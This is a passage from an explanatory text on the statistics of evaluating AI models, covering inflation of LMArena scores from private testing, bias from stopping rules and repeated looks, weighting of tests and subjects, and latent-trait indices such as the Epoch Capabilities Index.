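LMArena, the site's operator, now called Arena, objected to several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the versions' scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen that number arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models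 since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

The formula for the expected maximum explains most of the disagreement about the size of the gain. A gain of 11 points from 50 equally good versions implies a standard error of about five points per score. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the standard error were still only five points, nearly all of that spread would have to come from real differences between the versions, and luck would contribute less than two of the 50 points.

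Arena regards finding the best version as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It is a benefit if the company releases the winning version and the preferences of Arena's voters are the target, but neither is guaranteed. Simon Willison recounts on his weblog that the Llama 4 model that topped the ranking was different from the one Meta released. In such cases, users can learn little from the high score about the model they can get. Selection among 27 versions also favours the one that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best for other purposes. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose from several versions while the rival submitted only one.

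Private testing also gives developers more data. With three versions on the site instead of one, the share of prompts that Cohere collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on Arena's own ranking. But collecting new votes would not remove any gain there is, because the model has become better at prompts of this kind.

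The rules have since changed, though less than Singh and colleagues wanted. In its reply, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. LMArena (2025) dropped the threshold of ten in a policy updated on 8 September. Under that policy, any score that rests on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until the model has enough new votes, but the policy gives no number. All companies may still test several versions, and LMArena shares the results with them privately.

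### Replacing voters with judge models

Human votes are expensive, so many tests use judge models instead. Messing used 4,676 Arena contests, with a median of 163 per model, to estimate how using judge models changes the gain from publishing the best of 27 equally good versions. The gain is $m_{27}$, almost exactly 2, times the standard deviation of the evaluation's total noise.

| Who decides the winner of each contest | Gain with 4,676 contests (points) | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model (points) |
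|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over judges and prompts reduces the gain from 56 points to 32, or by about 43%. Averaging over only one of them leaves a gain of 46 points. This 43% reduction comes from comparing two ways of using judge models, so it doesn't mean that Arena could reduce the inflation in its human votes by that much.

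The projection assumes a typical number of votes at a model's launch. It agrees closely with Arena's own estimate, since a gain of 10 points from 27 versions also implies a standard error of about five points. But with a single judge, most of the gain remains no matter how many contests are run, because the judge's preferences and its reaction to the prompt stay the same.

Messing's estimate assumes that a developer can exploit this noise, for example by choosing the judge and prompt that give the best result. A ranking that uses the same judge for everybody takes away that choice. Developers could still adapt their models to the judge's preferences, which the estimate doesn't cover.

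### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is for developers to report how many versions they tried. A reader can then multiply the standard error by $m_K$ to estimate how much luck could have added to the best score. This is roughly an upper limit on the average inflation, because real differences between versions and correlated errors both reduce it. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions each company can test at a time, for example to three. With a standard error of five points, a limit of three would reduce the inflation from 10 points to about four. The publication rule is needed as well because a company could get around the limit by testing one batch of three after another.

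Disclosure works only if someone can count the versions. Arena can count them because every test runs on its site. When developers run a public test on their own computers, outsiders can't check how many prompts or partly trained models they tried first. It is also unclear what counts as a separate version when a developer makes hundreds of small changes.

*Shrinkage* uses the disclosed scores to correct the highest one. The evaluator moves it towards the average of all the versions, $\bar x$:

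$$\text{corrected score}=\bar x+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+s^2}\,(x_{\max}-\bar x).$$

If ten versions average 70% and the best scores 74.4%, and if real differences and noise are equally large, the corrected score is 72.2%. If the versions don't really differ, the corrected score is simply their average, 70%. (These formulas are for unrelated errors.)

Shrinkage requires no new runs, but it requires the scores of all the versions and a good estimate of how much they really differ. The evaluator can estimate this by subtracting $s^2$ from the variance of the observed scores, but the estimate is rough with ten versions. The correction also assumes that the versions' abilities follow a bell curve. If nine versions are ordinary and one is much better, shrinkage will lower the best version's score too much.

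A statistical model can overcorrect badly when it has little data. Zhang and colleagues tried PromptEval, which estimates the scores of many prompts from only part of the results. On mathematics with DSPy, its estimate was about eight points below the reference when it used 5% of the results. When it used all the results, its estimate was the same as the winner's uncorrected score, about 1.4 points above the reference.

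*Repeated splits* make weaker assumptions about how the versions differ and use every question for both selection and scoring. The evaluator has to run every configuration on the shortlist on the whole set of questions, but repeating the splits takes almost no extra computation. The main limitation is that SIREN estimates the value of its weighted rule only for one finished search and one shortlist. In the experiment with 200 separate questions, the configurations that the searches returned scored 0.8 points higher on average than the weighted rule did, although the uncertainty was much larger than that. Estimating the performance of the whole search procedure requires rerunning the search on different questions, which takes far more computation. Splitting also requires the results on individual questions, so a reader who knows only the published score can't use it.

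Testing on *fresh items* gives the most direct answer. In the airline example, the developer could choose the best of the ten versions and test it on 525 new bookings. That would add a tenth to the original 5,250 tests and give an unbiased score with a standard error of two points. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many versions the developer tried, how much they differed or how their errors were related.

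The new score has to exclude the old results. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release that are 11 points too favourable on average, adding 2,000 new votes still leaves its score almost seven points too high. If the score is meant to measure performance on a wider population of items, the items have to be new as well, because the developer may have picked the version that happens to suit the original ones.

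Many tests have few new items, and setting some aside makes both the choice and the final score less precise. Zhang and colleagues tried a single split on a programming test with only 64 tasks to divide between selection and scoring. In the searches with the smaller budget, the single-split score was 0.1 points from the reference on average, but a typical individual score was off by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for repeated splits. New items are also good for only one decision, because if the developer sees a disappointing score, rewrites the instructions and tests again on the same 525 bookings, those bookings have become part of the search.

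## Does deciding when to stop testing bias the average?

A stopping rule can bias the average even if the evaluator keeps every run. Suppose the airline agent books the right seat half the time, and an evaluator tests it in sessions. The evaluator ends each session after the first run if it succeeds, and otherwise makes one more run and then stops. Over 1,000 sessions, the expected results are as follows.

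| Outcome | Sessions | Runs | Successes | Session average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 500 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Failure, then success | 250 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Failure, then failure | 250 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 62.5% |

The mean of the session averages is 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high, and more sessions would not change that. Pooling the runs gives 750/1,500, or 50%, which is correct.

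The two results differ because pooling gives every run the same weight, while averaging by session does not. A first run that succeeds is the only run in its session, so it determines the whole session average. A failed first run is averaged with a second run, so it counts for half as much.

Pooling works because of *Wald's identity*, named after Abraham Wald, a pioneer of the statistics of sequential testing. If a session has $N$ runs and $S$ successes, and each run succeeds with probability $p$, then

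$$E[S]=p\,E[N].$$

The evaluator decides whether to make a run before seeing its result. Whatever happened earlier, that run succeeds with probability $p$, so each run adds $p$ to the expected number of successes. In the example, the expected 0.75 successes per session equals 0.5 × 1.5 runs. If $S$ is the number of successes in a session and $N$ the number of runs, the pooled average approaches $E[S]/E[N] = p$ over many sessions, though with 100 sessions it is still about a tenth of a percentage point too high on average. The mean of the session averages approaches $E[S/N]$, which generally differs from $p$.

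Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, extend Wald's identity to tests of several systems and derive the bias of a session average from it:

$$E\!\left[\frac{S}{N}\right]-p=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S/N,\,N)}{E[N]}.$$

In the example, the sessions with the highest averages are the shortest, so the covariance is negative (−0.1875). Dividing by 1.5 and changing the sign gives the bias of 12.5 points.

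The bias is larger if the evaluator keeps testing until the first success, however long that takes. Shin and colleagues show that the expected session average for a system with true success rate $p$ is $p\ln(1/p)/(1-p)$. This is 69% for a system that succeeds half the time, 26% for one that succeeds 10% of the time, and 4.7% for one that succeeds 1% of the time. A safety evaluator who stops at the first successful attack and reports $1/N$ as the success rate after $N$ attempts would overstate a 1% rate almost fivefold on average.

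Pooling removes the bias only if every session has the same success rate. Suppose each session tests a different item, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the items and 10% of the time on the others. The target is the average over items, 50%. Under the two-run rule, the session averages give 54.5%, but pooling gives 39%, because the hard items receive more runs. The evaluator can recover the 50% by using only the first run on each item, or by running every item the same number of times.

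### When the bias is negative

An evaluator who gives more runs to the systems that are doing well makes their averages too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work through a case with two options and three runs. Suppose two versions of the airline agent each succeed half the time. Each version gets one run, and the third run goes to whichever did better, or to the first version if they tie. The biases are

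$$-\tfrac12\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\tfrac12\,p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1),$$

so both versions have an expected average of 43.75% instead of 50%. A version that starts with a lucky success gets another run, which tends to pull its average back down. A version that starts with an unlucky failure may get no further runs, so nothing corrects its low average.

Nie and colleagues prove that, with any number of systems and after any fixed number of runs, every system's expected average is at or below its true success rate if two conditions hold. First, a better average must never make the evaluator less likely to choose a system for the next run. Second, if the evaluator passes over a system, that system's results must not affect which of the others gets the run. A system's expected average equals its true success rate only if the number of runs it receives does not depend on its own results.

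Shin and colleagues place this result in a more general setting that also includes stopping rules and the choice of which system to report. When the evaluator reports the system with the highest average, this choice leads to the winner's curse.

| Decision that depends on the results | Effect on the expected average |
|---|---|
| Give more runs to systems that are doing well | Too low |
| Stop sooner when the scores are high | Too high |
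| Report the system with the highest average | Too high |

Each row assumes that the other two decisions do not depend on the results. Reversing a rule reverses the bias. For example, an evaluator who tests the 50% agent until its first failure would get an expected session average of 31%. When all three decisions depend on the results, the total bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues determined the sign of the bias for lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best of several options. The average of the option it reports is always biased upward, even though the way it allocates runs would by itself bias averages downward.

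A classical formula gives the size of the bias for one common stopping rule. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an old one, item by item, and stops when the new model has solved 20 more items than the old. If the two models get different results on 40% of items, the difference in their scores has a variance of about 0.4 per item. Dividing this variance by the 20-item lead gives a bias of about 0.02, or two percentage points, so a true lead of five points appears as about seven.

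More runs within each session reduce these biases. In a companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo prove that the average of the chosen system converges to its true value if the number of runs behind it grows without limit. Growth in the *expected* number of runs is not enough. Suppose an evaluator permanently drops any system whose first result is extreme. As the budget grows, so does the expected number of runs per system, because the evaluator keeps most systems. But a dropped system's average will always equal its one extreme result.

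### Looking at the results repeatedly

Checking the results repeatedly causes a separate problem with confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator calculates it once, after a planned number of runs. If the evaluator calculates it at five equally spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%, and if the evaluator keeps checking indefinitely, an interval is certain to miss eventually. Someone who keeps testing until the interval excludes "no difference" will therefore eventually conclude that two identical systems differ.

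A biased average and too many false claims can each occur without the other. For example, if the evaluator checks the results ten times but always completes the planned runs, the final average is unbiased. But announcing a winner whenever any of the ten intervals excludes zero leads to too many false claims.

*Confidence sequences* solve the problem of repeated looks. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 95%, so the evaluator can look at any time and stop for any reason. The method dates back to the 1960s (Hait, 2026, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*). Another approach, common in clinical trials, is to schedule a fixed set of looks in advance and correct only for those.

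An *e-process* measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. In one example, the gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the agent succeeds at most half the time, staking 40% of the money at even odds on each run. The money grows by 40% after a success and shrinks by 40% after a failure. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however often the evaluator checks. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the gambler typically reaches £20 after roughly 40 runs. A confidence sequence can use the same kind of betting, with a separate gambler betting against each possible success rate. Its interval contains the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached £20.

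A test that can stop early has to meet a stricter standard at any given moment. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that alternates between two options and stops when the first is clearly ahead, with a 10% limit on false claims and at most 200 runs. By their formula, the first option needs a lead of 0.25 standard deviations at 200 runs, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary test that checks the results only once.

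Neither tool removes the bias from the average. In the same simulation, the test kept false claims within its limit, but the first option's average was too high and the second's was too low. The bias was larger when the first option really was better, because the test then stopped sooner. After an early stop, the interval from a confidence sequence is therefore more trustworthy than the average itself. An evaluator who needs an accurate average can, for example, run a new test of fixed length or use a statistical correction, such as the one Nie and colleagues propose, that accounts for how earlier results determined later runs.

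### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Stopping when the estimate is precise, rather than when the score is high, avoids most of the bias. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the paper's main experiment, optstop ended a test when the 97% credible interval for the average was less than five points wide, or when more runs were barely narrowing it. For a system with a success rate near 50%, lucky and unlucky streaks affect the width about equally. The number of runs is then almost uncorrelated with the average, so by the covariance formula the bias should be close to zero.

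Pilditch checked for this bias in nine settings, covering three types of score, each at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten runs each. The right-or-wrong scores came from older OpenAI models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The other two types came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a writing test, where Pilditch limited response length to vary the model's performance. Pilditch completed all 2,000 runs in each setting (1,980 in one) and recorded where the program would have stopped.

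| Type of score | Runs saved, mean | Runs saved, range | Mean difference from full run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 73.3% | 59% to 84% | 0.6 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 75.0% | 57% to 92% | 0.1 |
| Continuous | 95.1% | 93% to 97% | 1.1 |
| All nine settings | 81.1% | 57% to 97% | 0.6 |

The largest difference was 2.2 points. Pilditch also compared the full and truncated scores item by item and pooled the nine settings. The full scores were 0.03 points higher on average, with a 97% interval from −0.2 to +0.3, so there was no sign of systematic bias.

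However, the full run includes all the data from the truncated run, so the two scores were bound to agree to some extent. The item-by-item comparison also covers only items the truncated run reached. In the setting with the 2.2-point difference, the program stopped after reaching 100 of the 200 items. The two scores differed by only 0.3 points on those items, which suggests that most of the 2.2-point difference came from the other 100.

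The savings look large partly because the original plan was wasteful. Ten runs per item add little precision to an average, as the worked example with 400 items showed. Pilditch found that fixed samples of the same size as the truncated runs came within 1.7 points of the full score for right-or-wrong items and 0.3 points for continuous scores. Evaluators could therefore have gotten much of the saving by planning fewer runs, but with the program they don't have to guess the right number beforehand.

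Pilditch argues that Bayesian intervals need no correction when an evaluator checks the results repeatedly, because the intervals depend only on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped testing. But they may still contain the true value less often than their stated percentage. In a simulation with fixed numbers of runs, the program's 94% intervals contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time.

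When the success rate is very low, a few early failures can make the estimate look more precise than it is. In simulated data where 0.65% of runs succeeded, the program stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. The prior, centred on 50%, probably pulled this estimate up. A safeguard that requires an interval five times as narrow delayed stopping until 910 runs and brought the estimate down to 0.8%. In that experiment the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%, but its default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it.

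### Leaderboards that can be updated at any time

People look at a public ranking repeatedly, because the operator updates it as new results arrive and readers check it whenever they like. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to decide which leads to report. Its method, BB-EDGE, runs every model on the whole test, updates the evidence that each model in a pair beats the other, and repeats. It limits the chance of reporting even one false lead, across all pairs and updates, to 5%.

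The bets have to match the average that the leaderboard reports. Suppose one model is better on half the items and another is better by the same amount on the rest. A gambler who bet more on the first model's good items would make money even though the two averages are equal. BB-EDGE avoids this by making each stake proportional to the item's weight in the average. It groups items that depend on each other, such as the turns of one conversation, into a block and places one bet on the block.

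In simulations with ten models and 100 items, three conventional methods designed for a single look at the data exceeded the 5% limit by a wide margin, while BB-EDGE stayed within it. Gao and colleagues then tested ten open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. BB-EDGE resolved 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs of the test, while the fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six. Three closely matched models remained unresolved after 20 runs, and nine of those runs, taken individually, ranked the three differently from the overall average.

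BB-EDGE's guarantee covers performance on the fixed items under fixed conditions, so it applies to benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. It also requires independent runs. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds do not make runs independent if the runs share a cache or the state of a provider's servers. A certified lead can also be too small to matter. Granite-4.1-8B's lead over Phi-4 on GSM8K was 0.71 points, and it was no longer certified when the researchers required a lead of more than one point.

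### One interval for the whole or one for each part

Many tests cover several languages or types of task, and the evaluator may want to monitor each of them as well as the overall result. Hait compares the resources these designs need to measure the gap between two systems. If only the overall average matters, the evaluator can sample items in the proportions that users would send them, pool the results and calculate a single confidence sequence.

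The evaluator can also sample categories in proportions that differ from the target and correct for this with weights. If complicated bookings make up 10% of real requests but 50% of the test, each complicated booking gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each simple one gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In general, a result from category $j$ gets the weight $q_j/\pi_j$, where $q_j$ is the category's share of the target and $\pi_j$ is the probability of sampling it. The evaluator can change $\pi_j$ in response to earlier results, provided it is set before the next run and stays above zero for every category in the target. If the total number of runs is fixed, the weighted average is still unbiased. However, rarely sampled categories can get very large weights, which make the average noisy.

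If each category has its own confidence sequence, the evaluator can later combine the results in any proportions, but the overall interval is much wider. Hait calculates that with $J$ equally important and equally variable categories, it is at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide as the pooled interval. For ten languages, that factor is at least 3.2, and detecting the same overall gap takes roughly ten times as many runs. This calculation applies when the evaluator simply adds up the separate intervals. Hait notes that other ways of combining the evidence give a narrower interval for a single overall average.

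## How do the weights given to different tests change the average?

Evaluators often combine several tests into one score, and the tests can differ greatly in size. Suppose an airline tries two agents on two tests, one with 900 items on ordinary bookings and one with 100 items on finding new flights for passengers after a cancellation.

| | Bookings (900 items) | Cancellations (100 items) | Average by item | Average by test |
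|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 60.0% |
| System B | 75% | 70% | 74.5% | 72.5% |

Weighting by item counts every item equally, so the bookings test makes up 90% of the average and system A leads by 1.5 points. System B leads by 12.5 points when the average is weighted by test, with each test counting for half.

### Weighting by item and weighting by test

If the tests have sizes $n_t$ and scores $x_t$, and a bar stands for the plain average over tests, then

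$$\frac{\sum_t n_t x_t}{\sum_t n_t}-\bar x=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n,x)}{\bar n}.$$

The inclusion identity also applies here, with the size of a test in place of whether a run is included. Weighting by item favours systems that do best on the largest tests. Compared with the average by test, it raises A's score by 16 points, because A is much better at bookings, but B's by only two.

The right weights depend on what the airline wants to measure. If it wants to estimate the share of customer requests that the agent will complete, each test's weight should equal its share of real requests. The average by item is therefore right for an airline where bookings make up 90% of requests, and the average by test is right for a stormy day when half of all requests follow a cancellation. A has the higher average only if ordinary bookings make up more than six in seven requests, about 86%. The airline could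 also give cancellations more weight than their share of requests if it decides that a stranded passenger matters more than a lost booking.

Test sizes rarely match any of these targets, because they depend heavily on how many items the test's builders could find or write. The eight cybersecurity tests that Berriche and colleagues audited have 48,662 questions in total, 30,000 of them from RedSage-Bench. An average by item would give RedSage-Bench 62% of the weight, an average by test 12.5%, and an average over the 23 separately scored tasks 22%. More than 95% of RedSage-Bench's questions test knowledge, while more than 95% of AthenaBench's require analysis, so the weights determine which of these skills the average mostly reflects.

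An average by test also depends on how the items are divided into tests. If the airline divided its 900 bookings items into nine tests of 100, the average by test would become 76.0% for A and 74.5% for B, although no item or response had changed.

Giving a small test a large weight makes the average noisier. If each item is run once and the items are treated as a sample from a wider population, the standard error of the lead is 1.9 points when items are weighted equally (A leads by 1.5) and 3.5 points when tests are weighted equally (B leads by 12.5). The effect can be much stronger in real composites. In an average that weights AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro equally, one of AIME's 30 questions counts as much as 400 MMLU-Pro questions.

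### The mix of subjects inside a test

The same choice arises within a single test, because a plain average weights each subject by its number of questions. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied the consequences with 36 open models from five families on 19 multiple-choice tests. They divided each test into groups of questions that a model treats alike, judging by the probabilities it gives to possible answers. They then measured how evenly the model performs across the groups with a statistic called Harmony:

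$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i\propto w_i\,e^{-\left((x_i-\mu)/b\right)^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $w_i$ the share of questions in group $i$, $x_i$ the model's score on that group, $\mu$ its score on the whole test, and $b$ a scale that grows with the typical spread of the group scores. A group has a large $p_i$ if it is big and the model's score on it is close to $\mu$. Harmony is 1 when all the $p_i$ are equal and close to 0 when one group's $p_i$ makes up almost all of the total.

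Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that closely resembled others, which reduces the share of overrepresented subjects. They removed 5% to 50% of each test, with more removed from tests with low Harmony. Scores on high-Harmony tests, such as the reading test BoolQ, stayed fairly stable. Scores on low-Harmony tests, such as the biomedical research test PubMedQA, often shifted by a statistically significant amount. The pattern was the same when they removed an equal share of every test, so the larger shifts were not due to removing more questions alone.

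If pruning similar questions changes the score, the original score depended on the mix of questions. The pruned score is not necessarily closer to the truth, because pruning only replaces one set of weights with another. Pruning may also remove questions that the model found unusually easy or hard, because the rule uses the model's own answer probabilities to decide which questions are alike.

Harmony can be high even when scores differ widely between groups. Because $b$ grows with the spread of the scores, Harmony depends little on the size of the differences. For example, three equally large groups with scores of 20%, 60% and 100% have a Harmony of 0.98. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend Harmony as a supplement to scores by subject, which show these differences directly.

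Breaking scores down by subject brings back the problem of small samples. On MMLU's college physics questions, Qwen3-14B beat the smaller Qwen3-4B by 69.6% to 58.8%. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that the smaller model did better on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). These percentages match 5 and 4 correct answers out of 7 for special relativity, and out of 6 for electromagnetism. If the groups are that small, the models differ by only one question in each.

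Larger samples show that models with similar averages can have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 tests, with each question labeled by subject, skill and cultural focus. The researchers tested 15 open models on nearly 33,000 of the English questions. Among pairs of models whose overall scores were within five points of each other, the median difference was 1.24 points. But when the researchers took the size of the difference within each subject and averaged over subjects, the median was 4.70 points. Chance would make this figure positive even for two identical models, but with this many questions in six broad subjects, it would add only about a point. The rest comes from real strengths and weaknesses that cancel in the overall average. Almost 30% of all pairs of models changed order between science questions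 and questions on art and sports.

The BenchHub experiments also show how much a change of weights can change a score. The researchers repeatedly drew tests of 1,000 questions under four different mixes, two of which copied the subject shares of existing tests. Questions on the humanities and social science make up about a quarter of Chatbot Arena's prompts but more than half of the questions in MixEval, another general test. On average, a model's highest and lowest scores across the four mixes differed by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 points in Korean. The models stayed in broadly the same order, but some with adjacent ranks swapped places. In a selection of questions suited to a legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B-A3B came first and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B second, the reverse of their order on a general mix.

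### Averaging ranks

Tests with equal weights can have unequal influence on a ranking, because scores vary more between systems on some tests than on others. Suppose the scores of different systems have a standard deviation of 2 points on one test and 20 points on another, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. The first test contributes about 1% of the variance of the equally weighted average. A test on which nearly every system scores about 95% therefore has little effect on the order, even if it has the same weight as the others.

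Some evaluators average ranks instead of scores, which gives each test the same range. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) averaged both scores and ranks for 16 models in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. The Italian model EngGPT2 came out ahead of four other Italian models and behind GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B by either method.

A weakness of average ranks is that the order of two systems can depend on a third. In this example, system C is clearly the weakest of the three.

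| | Each of tests 1 to 3 | Each of tests 4 and 5 | Average score | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 50% | 62% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| System B | 65% | 60% | 63% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| System C | 40% | 55% | 46% | – | 2.6 |

Without C, A comes first on three of the five tests and has the better average rank. C scores between B and A on tests 4 and 5, so adding C moves A from second to third on those two tests. B's ranks don't change, so B now has the best average rank. The average scores of A and B are the same with or without C.

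Some rankings report the share of rivals that a system beats, averaged over tests. This is the average rank on a different scale, so it has the same weakness. A developer with several systems could exploit it by entering weak ones that fall between its main system and a rival. An operator can prevent this by fixing the list of systems that determine the ranks before new ones arrive.

Converting scores to ranks also discards the size of each lead. Two systems with adjacent ranks on a test are one rank apart whether their scores differ by 0.1 points or 30. Random error therefore has the greatest effect on average ranks when many systems have similar scores.

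### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Averages of scores and of ranks both assume that all the systems took the same tests, which is often untrue. *Latent-trait models* drop this assumption by estimating how able each system is and how hard each item is at the same time. In the version that Hofmann and colleagues use, system $i$ solves item $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

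where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability and $b_j$ the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system has an even chance of solving it. The item's *discrimination*, $a_j$, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers from many systems. The item values can then be held fixed to estimate the ability of a new system.

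The model turns out to be another way of choosing weights. Write $u_{ij}$ for system $i$'s result on item $j$, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The best-fitting ability satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j u_{ij}=\sum_j a_j p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of correct answers, with each item weighted by its discrimination. If two systems are given the same items, the one with the larger weighted sum gets the higher ability. The difficulties affect how far apart the two abilities are, but correcting for difficulty can change their order only when the systems are given different items.

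Hofmann and colleagues use this freedom to give each system its own test. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, repeatedly picks the item with the highest $a_j^2\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ at the current estimate of the system's ability. This favours items with high discrimination that the system has about an even chance of solving. They estimated the item parameters from 102 language models and then tested six others at various stages of training.

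When models were ranked by plain accuracy on 50 random items, a model's estimated rank was on average 15.2 places from its rank on a second test of the same capability. Weighting the random items with a latent-trait model reduced the distance to 11.1 places, and choosing the items as well reduced it to 8.8, so more than half of the improvement came from the weighting. The selection method also avoids faulty items, because a wrong answer key usually gives an item low discrimination. A random hundred MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in a hundred that the method picked.

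However, an item gets a high discrimination because its results agree with those of the other items, not because it matters to a user. If a collection has thirty coding tests and three legal knowledge tests, the shared ability will probably be close to coding skill, and the legal tests will get little weight, even though a law firm would want them to count most.

The item values also go out of date. Items that none of the original 102 models solved look equally hard, so the method can't distinguish between them when a stronger model arrives. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the values regularly.

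### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 tests, according to Epoch AI. The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each test a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $s_b$. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the link between them as an S-shaped curve, which can be written

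$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on test } b\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

When a model has taken more than one test, its scores can be used to compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose both slopes are 1, and a model scores 73% on an old test and 27% on a new one. By the formula, its capability is one unit above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is two units harder. A second model takes only the new test and scores 50%. Its capability must equal the new test's difficulty, so it is one unit above the first model's, and the formula predicts a score of 88% on the old test.

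Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models rank as more capable if they do well on hard tests, and that tests rank as harder if capable models fail to score highly on them. Although each ranking depends on the other, the data determine both as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. The index can therefore compare two models even when the tests that were useful for one are too easy for the other. If no model had taken both the old and the new test, and no chain of other models and tests linked them, the data could not determine how much harder one test was than the other.

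Even with plenty of overlap, the results can't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling all the distances between capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 by convention, and says it may revisit these values. How much a ten-point gain raises a test score depends on the curve. It can raise the percentage score a lot on a test of the right difficulty and hardly at all on one that is far too easy.

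The estimates also depend on which results are missing. If developers publish scores mainly for tests their models do well on, the fitted capabilities will be too high, just as an average is too high when failed runs are more likely to be left out. Fitting a curve to the published scores does not correct for this.

The strongest assumption is that one number describes each model. Epoch AI compares it to the Elo rating of a chess player. If one model is better at mathematics and another at writing, a single number can't predict both results, and the order of the two models depends on how many tests of each kind are in the collection. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate ability for each of their six tests, after a single ability for all six gave worse results. (Models with several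 abilities at once also did worse in their trials, so more dimensions are not automatically better.)

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes the related objection that no single scale of difficulty fits both people and AI models, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models. The post extends Epoch AI's statistical model to four abilities, so a person and an AI model can have different profiles.

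Even when a single factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, the remainder can be enough to reorder models of similar strength. Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that one factor explained 95% of the variance. Yet within two pairs of very similar tasks, the models' rankings on one task agreed only weakly with their rankings on the other, with rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement came from scoring rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earned credit. The models ranged from small open ones to large commercial ones, so the gap between strong and weak models probably accounts for much of the 95%.

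### Whether tests of the same property agree

Weights matter little when all the tests put systems in the same order. Suppose an evaluator averages two tests whose scores are equally spread out, once with weights of 90% and 10% and once with equal weights. The two averages have a correlation of 0.98 if the test scores have a correlation of 0.9, 0.78 if the scores are uncorrelated, and 0.59 if the scores have a correlation of −0.5.

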